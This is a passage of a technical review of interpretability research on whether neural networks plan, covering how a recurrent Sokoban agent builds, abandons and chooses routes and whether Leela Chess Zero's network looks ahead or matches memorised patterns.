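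Taufeeque and colleagues erased part of the network's memory to find out where it keeps the plan between moves. At each step, they replaced the activations in a group of channels with those the network would have produced from a blank memory after seeing only the previous observation. This kept whatever the network can work out in a single step but removed anything it had built up over several. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the team also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels evidently hold most of the information that the network accumulates over time, though the 10.5% drop suggests that the other channels hold some of it.

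(Bush and colleagues had trained their probes on the cell state. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the cell state looks much like the hidden state but matters less. Replacing it with its average at the start of every step lowered performance by about 21%. The same treatment of the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level.)

### How a route starts and grows

One channel influences another through a kernel, which is a three-by-three grid of weights. To update a square, the network multiplies each of the nine activations on and around it by the corresponding weight and adds the results.

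The encoder converts the picture of the board into features and starts the routes. It has no nonlinear steps, so the team could multiply its weights by those of the next layer to get a single nine-by-nine kernel from the picture to each channel. The kernels for the box-right channels respond to a box a few squares to the left or a target a few squares to the right, so a short segment of rightward arrows appears beside each box and another leads into each target. The kernels for the other directions work the same way.

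Plan-extension kernels then lengthen these segments. If the box-right channel is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, where the box would arrive. A backward kernel activates it at the square to the left, from which the box could have come. Turn kernels connect different directions, so a box arriving from above can go on to the right. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only where they cannot continue straight.

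A simplified formula, which leaves out the gates and treats the three layers as one, may make this clearer. Let r be the activation of the box-right channel and d that of the box-down channel. At a square x, the new value of r is roughly

r′(x) = S[ e(x) + s·r(x) + a·r(left of x) + b·r(right of x) + t·d(above x) − u·d(x) − o(x) ]

Here S is a function that keeps the result within fixed limits, and e(x) is the encoder's contribution. The term with s lets an active square stay active. The terms with a and b extend the route forwards and backwards, and the term with t adds a turn. The last two terms are negative. The term with u makes the two directions compete, and o(x) is large where something blocks the way. A full version would have similar terms for up and left.

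Without o(x), the routes would continue through walls and past targets. Taufeeque and colleagues traced one case in which the kernels that extend a rightward route also added positive values at the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that represent targets contributed negative values at those squares, which cancelled the unwanted extension.

Each layer has its own path channels and extends them in turn, so a route can grow by several squares in one time step. On a 20×20 level, the routes reached 7 to 10 squares out from the box and the target within the first four steps. This is about two squares per step, far below the nine the architecture allows.

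### How the network abandons a route

The extension kernels carry negative activations as well as positive ones. If a route runs into a wall, the activation there turns negative, and the backward kernel passes this negative value back one square at a time, erasing the route from its far end. A negative value at the start of a route can travel forwards in the same way.

The conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, describes an example in which the network had built a route through three points, D1, D2 and D3, that ended at a wall. At step 5 the activations at the wall were negative, and the negative values spread back towards D1. A different route, going right from D1, could then become active. By step 9 it had joined the segment growing back from the target, which gave a correct solution.

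Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by making the negative values at the wall positive. The network then kept the route and tried to connect the two segments through the wall. They also ran a broader test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where the activation at a planned square had fallen by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. If the negative neighbour caused the fall, making the neighbour positive should prevent it. This prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-term ones.

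The team explains the lower figure by saying that negative values in short-term channels also serve other functions, such as suppressing rival directions and avoiding pushes that would leave a box stuck. This is plausible, but they didn't separate out these cases to check. So the evidence for backtracking is considerably better for the distant parts of a plan than for the next few moves.

The DRC backtracks when a failed route stops suppressing an alternative, which then appears. An ordinary search program instead keeps a record of untried options and returns to the last junction when a route fails. Nothing in the DRC's mechanism corresponds to this record.

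### Choosing between two equally good routes

The network chooses between directions through what Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and each reinforces itself. The long-term channels don't take part, so the network can keep a plan for a later push while it chooses the next push.

In the grid below, a box starts in the top left corner and its target is in the bottom right. The agent can walk on the open floor around the outside. Each arrow shows which box-movement channel should be active if the box goes that way.

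| box | → | → | ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| ↓ | wall | wall | ↓ |
| → | → | → | target |

Both routes are the same length, and each has one turn. They share the box's square, where the down and right channels compete. The timings that follow come from a level Taufeeque and colleagues built with this kind of choice.

By the second tick, both routes are visible. The encoder has activated the squares below the box in the down channel and the squares beside it in the right channel. It has also activated the squares that lead into the target from the left and from above. At the box's square, the down and right channels are about equally active.

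Over the next six ticks, the extension kernels fill in the straight stretches, and the turn kernels fill in the corners. In the top right corner, for example, the right channel at the neighbouring square and the segment growing back from the target both activate the down channel. Negative contributions at the target keep the routes from running past it.

At the sixth tick, the down channel becomes dominant at the box's square. The activations along the other route then fade, leaving a plan to push the box down first. The network chose this route two ticks before the routes had finished growing, so it apparently doesn't compare two finished routes before choosing.

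A made-up example shows how a tiny advantage can decide between two directions. Suppose that at each tick the new value of each channel is 1.3 times its old value minus 0.3 times its rival's. If down starts at 0.52 and right at 0.48, their sum stays at 1 but the gap between them grows by 60% per tick. After six ticks down is at 0.84 and right at 0.16, and one tick later right falls below zero. In the real network, down reinforces itself more strongly than right does, which breaks an exact tie.

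Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, after which both routes stayed active. They demonstrated this on only one level, but they had designed that level to isolate the effect.

The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects sooner, but when the team started the network with two partly built routes, it sometimes chose the longer one.

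### How well the account holds up

The clear pattern in the extension kernels is an average over many channels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels connecting one box-down channel to another, many had the expected pattern but most did not. A single extension step must therefore depend on many kernels acting together, and some of the weights may do things that this account leaves out.

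The same structure appeared when the team retrained the network from four other random starting points. They labelled these networks' channels automatically, by checking how well each one predicted future moves. All four networks had short-term and long-term path channels, with 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. They also had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had a clear winner-takes-all pattern. The automatic labels are less reliable than the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100 for box and agent channels on the original network. But it seems safe to conclude that the DRC(3,3) usually learns to plan this way in Sokoban.

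The winner-takes-all pattern also develops early. Using copies of the network saved during training, the team compared the average weight connecting each direction to itself with the average weight connecting it to other directions. Both were close to zero for the first 10 million steps. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, the same-direction weights were positive and the weights between different directions were negative. Both then grew stronger without changing sign. Taufeeque and colleagues found in their 2024 study that most of the benefit from thinking steps developed in the first 70 million steps, so the mechanism was in place before the network benefited much from extra thinking time.

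A harder test of the account is whether it can explain the network's failures. The network's last layer accepts only 10×10 boards, but its recurrent layers can process boards of any size, so in 2024 the team replaced the last layer with a small probe for the next action. They tested the network on zigzag levels, which have simple solutions but require pushing boxes a long way. It solved these levels up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had.

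The path channels show why. A route's activation weakens as the route gets longer, and on large boards it dies out after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension passed on 90% of the activation, for example, 35% would be left after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Training on small boards did not require the network to learn stronger weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 version of the level that requires backtracking, which it had previously solved only at 20×20. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically. Presumably the activation along wrong routes had become too strong for the negative values to erase.

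This is good evidence that fading routes cause the failures, but it doesn't isolate the role of the path channels, because the team scaled all the recurrent kernels, including those of channels that don't represent paths. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, which would be unexpected if only the path channels mattered.

Some behaviour remains unexplained. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets rather than in every direction, provided the box and target are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart, and nobody knows which weights are responsible. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which route the network chooses even when the best route stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of the 21 unlabelled channels contain heuristics that matter mainly on difficult levels.

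### Does the network search?

Bush and colleagues had already concluded that their agent's planning strongly resembles a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. They based this on examples from their probes. Routes grew from boxes and from targets, often several at once. In one example the agent dropped an obvious route for a longer one that worked, and in another it changed which box it would push to which target. It also formed plans for the boxes in levels from which the researchers had removed its character.

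Taufeeque and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2024, with low confidence. They saw plans change over time, but they didn't find two plans represented at once or any mechanism for evaluating plans and choosing between them, which their definition of search requires. They also looked for signs of evaluation in two ways and found none.

In one test, the team trained probes to recover the network's own value estimate from its activations. A probe with access to the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer, while probes given one square at a time explained 41.0 to 79.2%. If the network gave each route its own value, the one-square probes might have produced different numbers along different routes, but the team found no such pattern in the resulting maps. A probe given the activations averaged over the whole board did almost as well as the full-board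 probe, which suggests that the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent planned to step on. Every step carries the same penalty, so this count largely determines the remaining reward.

The other was a comparison with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly expands the position with the shortest estimated total path from start to goal. If the DRC searched similarly, it should need many thinking steps on the levels where A* has to expand many positions. The team found at most a weak correlation.

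Neither result is much evidence against search. The team trained the value probe to predict the value of the agent's overall situation, so it wasn't trained to detect the scores of rejected routes. A* examines arrangements of the whole board one after another, while the DRC extends routes for several boxes at the same time, so the time the DRC needs should depend more on route length than on the number of possible arrangements. This fits the results from Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, where longer corridors took more thinking steps. The comparison does show that the DRC doesn't search like A*, and Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged at the time that it might be searching with a different heuristic.

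The later study of the weights filled both gaps the team had reported. It showed that two routes can be active at once and that the winner-takes-all kernels choose between them, which settled the dispute about whether the network represents competing routes and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues now agree with Bush and colleagues that the network performs bidirectional search.

It isn't settled whether the process meets every part of the definition of search. Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a transition model that predicts which states an action can lead to, a heuristic for choosing what to explore, and a value function for choosing a plan. The DRC has a version of each, but some match the definition only loosely.

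The DRC differs most clearly from a conventional Sokoban solver in how it represents the state. A conventional solver represents the whole board after each push, including the position of every box, while the DRC mostly plans for each box separately. This may explain a failure from the 2024 study, in which the agent put a box on a target, took it off to make way for a second box, and then kept swapping the two indefinitely. Such failures are rare, so the network must usually coordinate its plans for different boxes somehow.

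The extension kernels are a transition model in a limited sense. They encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, and the stopping signals encode that it can't enter a wall. They don't produce a picture of the board after several boxes have moved. In the abstract of the published version, Taufeeque and colleagues more carefully call the kernels "part of a learned transition model" and the algorithm "planning-like".

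The definition matters most for evaluation. When a route meets a wall, it loses its activation, so the network in effect rejects it for a predicted consequence. When two workable routes compete, the one with the stronger activation wins, but it is debatable whether this strength is an estimate of how good the outcome will be. In their talk, Taufeeque and colleagues called it "sort of a value function".

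*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network that finds a path without comparing routes. It is earlier work from FAR AI, the organisation behind the Sokoban studies by Taufeeque and colleagues. The network solves mazes without loops by marking dead ends as negative and spreading the mark back through every junction whose branches have all failed, which leaves only the path. The report calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but a maze without loops has only one route between them. The DRC also eliminates dead ends by spreading negative values, and it has a further mechanism for choosing when more than one route survives.

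We can therefore reasonably describe the DRC as searching for a route for each box, if search can include selection by a criterion that isn't an explicit forecast of reward. The case is weaker for the level as a whole, where the order of the pushes matters a lot. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain what determines when the network switches boxes. It might compare different orders by a mechanism nobody has found, or the order might result from the separate routes and a collection of heuristics.

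## Does the chess network consider future moves when it picks one?

The Sokoban network can spread its planning over several moves, but the network in Leela Chess Zero has to choose each move in a single pass, with no memory of earlier passes. It still seems to use future moves in some positions. The main evidence is in a 2024 paper by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

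### The network and its training

In normal play, Leela combines a Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that suggests moves and evaluates positions. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. A bot that uses a slightly smaller version of the network, also without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

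The network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and has 109 million weights. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, rather than one for each fragment of text as in a language model. Each square has a list of 768 numbers, which 15 layers update in turn. Each layer contains 24 attention heads, which copy information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention entry, a number that determines how much information one square takes from the other, so each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries.

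After the last layer, the value head predicts whether the player will win, draw or lose. The policy head gives every move a score, using only the square s that the piece leaves and the target square t where it lands:

score(s → t) = a(hₛ) · b(hₜ)

Here hₛ and hₜ are the final activations at the two squares, and a and b are small learned functions. The network then converts the legal moves' scores into probabilities. Since the current move's score depends only on its two squares, Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

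Leela's training was very different from the Sokoban agent's. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the target that Leela's policy head learns to match. In each position of a training game, the tree search visits some moves more often than others. If N(m) is the number of visits to move m, the target probability is

π(m) = N(m) / (sum of N over all moves)

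and training minimises −Σ π(m) log p(m), where p(m) is the network's own probability for the move. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. For the version that Jenner and colleagues studied, an earlier network and its search had produced the training data. The network therefore learned to imitate the output of an external tree search that had the rules of chess built in. It isn't model-free in the sense that the Sokoban agent is, and it can't show that reward alone leads to planning.

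The case still matters because the visit counts used in training recorded how often the search explored each first move, but not the lines of play that led it to explore some moves more than others. The network could have learned to match the counts with heuristics alone, or developed some look-ahead of its own. Chess is also much more complicated than Sokoban, and Leela's developers built the network to win games, whereas the Sokoban agents were built for research.

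(The original network also receives the last eight positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work from the current position alone, so that they could alter a position without having to invent a history for it. This didn't reduce its playing strength.)

### Choosing the puzzles

Good players choose many chess moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where heuristics were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The first move in this line is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move.

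In one of the puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has to take it, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. A rule of thumb such as "don't put pieces where pawns can take them" would rule out the knight move, which works because it lets the rook give checkmate two moves later.

To find more puzzles like this, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker chess network with only 390,000 weights. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, since the puzzle might then be easy to solve by heuristics. They also dropped it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because if Leela had failed a puzzle, they wouldn't have known which of many wrong lines to look for inside it. To make sure the line was predictable, they kept only puzzles where the weak network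 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

The filtering favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved.

### Which squares the choice depends on

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where the network keeps the information it needs. For each puzzle, they made an altered copy by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to reduce Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% while making little difference to the weak network. They wanted to isolate what Leela computes that the weak network doesn't. They then patched in activations from the altered copy, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log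 odds of the correct move fell. For a move with probability p, the log odds are log(p / (1 − p)).

In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a rook on h4 no longer gives mate. Patching had its largest effect at a different square in each part of the network:

- **Early layers:** h6, because this is the only square where the two inputs differ.
- **Middle layers:** h4, where the rook will land on the third move.
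- **Late layers:** g6, where the knight lands on the first move, because the policy head computes the move's score from this square.

The importance of h6 and g6 follows from how the experiment and the network work, but the importance of h4 does not. The rook is still on d4, and the move the network has to choose doesn't involve h4.

The same pattern held across the 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 or so other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. That effect averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. The comparison is strict because the third move's target was chosen in advance, while the other square was selected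 for having the largest effect.

Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they measured the value head's estimated probability of winning instead of the policy head's choice of move. Both heads use the same 15 layers, so this isn't independent evidence, but it shows that the information also affects how the network evaluates the position.

### Moving information between squares

Information about the rook's move to h4 can affect the choice of a knight move to g6 only if the network carries that information from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square (h4 in the example) to the first move's (g6).

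They then set only this entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries in the head to zero had a much smaller effect. The head's position in the network also fits the patching results, since the third move's square matters most in layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square becomes more important after layer 12.

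L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism, because removing the entry has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles. The head also seems to specialise in sacrifices. When the first two moves land on different squares, the other 4,095 entries together mattered more than the one from the third move's square.

The network also has to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the network uses these heads to look ahead, a rook head might carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 would attack.

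To test this, they blocked all information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that makes that move. The only exception was information going to the square the piece comes from. In the example, the rook heads could still carry information from h4 to d4, so the network could represent the rook's move but not the check that follows from it. (The example only illustrates the method. The actual test used puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out.)

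The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect, so the intervention probably wasn't just damaging the network in general. But the same heads probably also do simpler jobs, such as registering which squares a rook attacks now, so some of the effect may not come from look-ahead.

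### Reading the third move from the activations

The patching results show that the third move's square holds something important, but not that it identifies the move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the move, modelled on the way L12H12 compares two squares. Given the first move's target square t, the probe scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

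score(y) = (U h_y) · (V hₜ)

U and V are learned matrices that reduce the 768 numbers at each square to 32. A second probe of the same form takes the predicted target and picks the square the piece comes from. In the example, the first probe starts from g6 and should choose h4, and the second should then choose d4.

The team trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%. Sandmann and colleagues mainly studied puzzles where the network finds the solution in a middle layer and then overrides it, but they also repeated the analysis on 23,601 solved puzzles and got 90%.

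The network with random weights is a fairly weak baseline, because it computes nothing useful about chess. As in Sokoban, a probe on the trained network might infer the later move from facts about the current board, such as that a rook can reach the h-file. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a stricter comparison for a different kind of chess network, which draws its move on an image of the board. Probes on its activations predicted the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than probes given a description of the board and the correct first move. A similar baseline for Leela would show how much of the 92% comes from computation that a probe can't easily do.

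The probe finds the third move by comparing the same two squares that L12H12 connects, and cutting that connection makes the network less likely to play the correct first move. Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses information about the third move, though a network that had learned to recognise common sacrifices might need information from the same squares.

### How far ahead the network looks, and in which positions

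Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for the square a move lands on. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. The effect of patching the third move's square depended a lot on the puzzle type.

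| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures on that square | Weak |

The effect followed the same order for the fifth move. It depended on how the third, fourth and fifth moves were related, so it was strong in 11223 puzzles, moderate in 11234 puzzles and weak in 11233 puzzles. L12H12 responded to many of the same patterns, and in some puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square. Cruz concludes that the network has learned mechanisms that apply at several points in a line, instead of a separate rule for each point. This explanation doesn't fit every type of puzzle, and the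 order held only partly for the seventh move.

Different heads also matter in different positions. L12H12 is most important when the line ends in checkmate, and another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. In 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head stood out. The network therefore seems unlikely to use one general look-ahead procedure for every position.

Cruz reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. This counts both players' moves, so the seventh is only the player's fourth. The evidence is strong for the third move, reasonably good for the fifth in some types of puzzle, and marginal for the seventh. In Cruz's set of about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect. A probe for that square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights.

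It is still unclear how the network uses the opponent's replies. A player who works through a line has to consider them, but patching the square of the second or fourth move had no significant direct effect when the player's own moves didn't use that square. Probes could still identify these squares with high accuracy, so the network does have the information. Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations, either of which could be right. The opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, which they selected partly for predictable replies. Also, if the network no longer accounted for the opponent's best reply, it wouldn't rate the player's first move any lower.

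We also don't know how often any of this happens in ordinary games. In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner writes that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though this is an informal observation. When the team didn't use the weak network to filter the puzzles, the results were noisy and the effects often small. Jenner thinks this was because pattern matching could solve many of those puzzles. He notes that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in normal positions. The average effects come from a narrow selection of difficult positions that Leela gets right, so they don't show that look-ahead determines most of its moves.

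### One line or several

Jenner and colleagues experimented only on puzzles with one clearly best line. Their results show that the network looks ahead, but they don't test whether it compares lines, which search requires. Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without comparing lines. It might follow one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, choose a move that looks safe without working out where it leads. He strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but adds that it could do so without explicitly representing the aim of winning.

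Cruz looked for evidence that the network compares alternatives, using puzzles where it was undecided between two first moves. The network had to give each of these moves a probability of at least 30% and be at least 70% confident of each later move in both lines. Neither line could be a forced mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of about 4.06 million puzzles, only 609 met these conditions.

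Here A is the main line and B is the alternative. Cruz patched one square at a time with activations from an altered position in which both first moves were bad. Patching the target of either line's first move made the network more likely to play the other line's first move. This is expected because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so making one move less attractive makes the others more likely. More interestingly, patching the target of B's *third* move often made A's first move more likely too. The network seems to have represented a later move in the competing line and taken it into account.

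These results come from small groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, the network also rated one of the two moves noticeably higher. So the evidence here is weaker than for look-ahead along one line.

It also leaves open how the comparison works. In these puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines. The network might build up support for each first move separately and compare the totals only when it converts scores into probabilities. That would be different from the Sokoban network, where competing routes suppress each other while they are still forming. It could still count as a rough kind of search if the support for each move reflects how well its line turns out. (In a few puzzles that Cruz built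 by hand, with two different ways to force checkmate, L12H12 did connect squares from different lines, so the separation may not be complete.)

Newer work supports the idea that the network processes rival moves separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a later and stronger Leela network. They broke its computation down into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". For each of the network's top two moves, they found the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, 7.05% of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen features. Removing a feature also affected other features for the same move more than those for the rival move.

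This shows that BT4 works on several candidate moves in parallel, but not that it looks ahead along several lines. A network that used only heuristics could also score each move with its own set of features, and the policy head makes this more likely because it computes each score from just two squares. Lin and colleagues traced look-ahead in one position, but their overlap figures don't separate features that represent future moves from features that describe the current board.

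BT4's results on checkmate puzzles are also hard to interpret. Without external search, it solved 99.6% of puzzles with a mate in one, 89.0% with a mate in three and 70.7% with a mate in five. A mate in five takes nine moves by Cruz's count, two more than the longest lines in which Cruz found any effect. BT4 may look further ahead than the older network, or it may often find the right first move without calculating the full line to mate.

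## Could recognising familiar patterns explain the chess results?

Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's choice of move depends on information stored at the square of a later move. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as p.b. accepted this finding but doubted that it showed look-ahead. In p.b.'s view, the network has memorised many multi-move patterns, which are kinds of position where a particular sequence of moves tends to work.

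The knight sacrifice on g6 lets White's rook give checkmate on h4. A network could learn from examples that this sacrifice is often right when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes recommend the move when it doesn't work. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

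This network would also need information about whether the rook can use h4. Patching h4 would remove that information, and a probe could pick out the rook's move because it is part of the pattern. So p.b. argued that patching and probing can't distinguish the two explanations, even in principle. Both explanations require the same information to be in the network, and they differ only in how it got there.

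A network that looks ahead combines two general skills, predicting likely moves and judging the positions they lead to. It could play through the sacrifice and find the bishop's block even if no training game had contained one. A pattern-recognising network might have a general way to work out where a bishop can go, but it would not learn to connect the bishop's retreat with this sacrifice until it had seen examples. p.b. predicted that the network would be unable to find a tactical pattern if someone removed that pattern from the training data.

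Later work hasn't settled the question. Cruz describes the mechanisms he found, which apply at several points in a line of moves, as a general form of pattern matching. He says he can't tell whether the network is planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows how the methods can mislead, using another chess transformer's representation of pins, where a piece can't move because it shields its king. A probe detected pins well, and shifting the activations in the direction it found changed the network's predicted outcome. However, an equal shift in the direction for a broader concept, a king in line with a long-range piece, had a larger effect. The network's recommended move also rarely changed. This last problem applies less to Jenner and colleagues, who measured the effect on the probability of the correct move.

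### A test on composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested the idea using Leela's value head. If the network plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, the value head should predict an almost certain win. If it plays the move because similar moves have often worked, the predicted chance of winning could be much lower.

The test used composed problems, which people design to be hard to guess and which often look unlike positions from real games. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess composition association. Removing problems with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the challenge is finding the fastest mate, which Leela was not trained to do. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move,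 of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them, but three other results suggested that it hadn't worked out why the move won:

- Deeper mates weren't harder. Leela solved them more often than shallow ones, perhaps because composers of short problems have to put all the surprise into the first move.
- The predicted chance of winning was about 40% on solved mates, however deep they were, and about 30% on unsolved ones.
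- When White was far enough behind in material, the average predicted chance of winning fell to zero, even on problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

By a rough calculation, these figures leave room for look-ahead in about one in seven of the solved mates. If Leela gave the win 100% in a fraction f of them and its usual 30% in the rest, then 100f + 30(1 − f) = 40, so f is about 1/7. p.b. thought that even the ten-point gap might only reflect differences between the solved and unsolved problems. They conceded that look-ahead might occasionally contribute, but ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of the explanation for Leela's success.

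Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard to be informative. Leela may not analyse many of them correctly, and may find the first move partly by luck because it looks natural. His team had filtered its puzzles with the weak network partly to exclude such lucky moves. p.b. had considered a similar filter but expected people to object that the test was rigged, because it would select puzzles that weak networks fail and then show that stronger ones do badly too.

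Jenner's reply is a good defence of his own results. He and his colleagues claimed only that Leela looks ahead in a narrow set of puzzles that it solves, and a failure to look ahead in much stranger positions doesn't contradict this. But p.b.'s results count against the idea that Leela has a general procedure for calculating, since such a procedure should work in strange positions too.

Newer results complicate the finding about depth. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tested BT4, the later Leela network, on checkmate puzzles from Lichess. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the network chose a correct move at every step, which automatically makes longer lines harder. Dividing the score for each mate length by the score for mates one move shorter gives a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right. This assumes that after a correct first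 move, the rest of the puzzle is about as hard as an average puzzle one move shorter.

| Mate in | Whole line correct | First move correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Deeper mates seem to be harder for BT4 when they come from ordinary games. p.b. had said that look-ahead should produce this result, but memorised patterns could produce it too, since long combinations are rarer in training and depend on more details. The depth of the mate therefore doesn't help much to distinguish between the two explanations.

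The value head's behaviour is better evidence, and here the newer results support p.b. Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 further by having it play against itself, after which it found some winning moves it had previously missed. In those positions, its predicted chance of winning minus its predicted chance of losing had a median of 0.02 before the extra training and still only 0.08 to 0.10 afterwards, although the network now strongly preferred the winning move. In five of the six positions they examined closely, the original value head already rated the winning move above the one the network played. A network that always looked one move ahead and used its own evaluation would presumably have chosen differently.

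Whether BT4 finds a mate in one can depend on pieces irrelevant to the mate. Lin and colleagues found a position where White's queen could give checkmate immediately, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed a white pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. A procedure that tried the queen move and checked for mate would give the same result with or without that pawn. BT4 finds nearly every mate in one, but its rare failures like this are hard to explain if it checks each candidate move by calculation.

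### Is there a boundary between patterns and look-ahead?

Jenner doubts that the two explanations are distinct, because simple pattern recognition can generalise by gradual steps into a very general algorithm. A network could learn the g6 sacrifice for exactly those squares, or it could use the same mechanism for the mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 is in effect pinned and so doesn't protect g6, which would help when some other piece captures there. Exceptions could generalise in the same way. If the network learns that a bishop can block a rook's checkmate on h4, it might apply this only on h4, anywhere on the h-file, to every rook checkmate, or also when the rook is trapping a queen.

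Jenner's continuum runs from a lookup table that stores a move for every position to a brute-force tree search with no heuristics. He thinks Leela is far from both ends. He cites the attention heads that seem to consider future moves in a broad range of positions as evidence that it isn't close to the lookup end.

p.b. answered that the argument doesn't need a sharp boundary. It needs only a part of the continuum that is clearly pattern recognition but would still produce the patching and probing results. In p.b.'s view, everything Jenner described was still pattern recognition, however broad the patterns. Real look-ahead would let a network be highly certain about a forced mate of a kind it had never seen. p.b. compared this with their own experience of chess, where they recognise the g6 sacrifice at a glance but have to make an effort to calculate.

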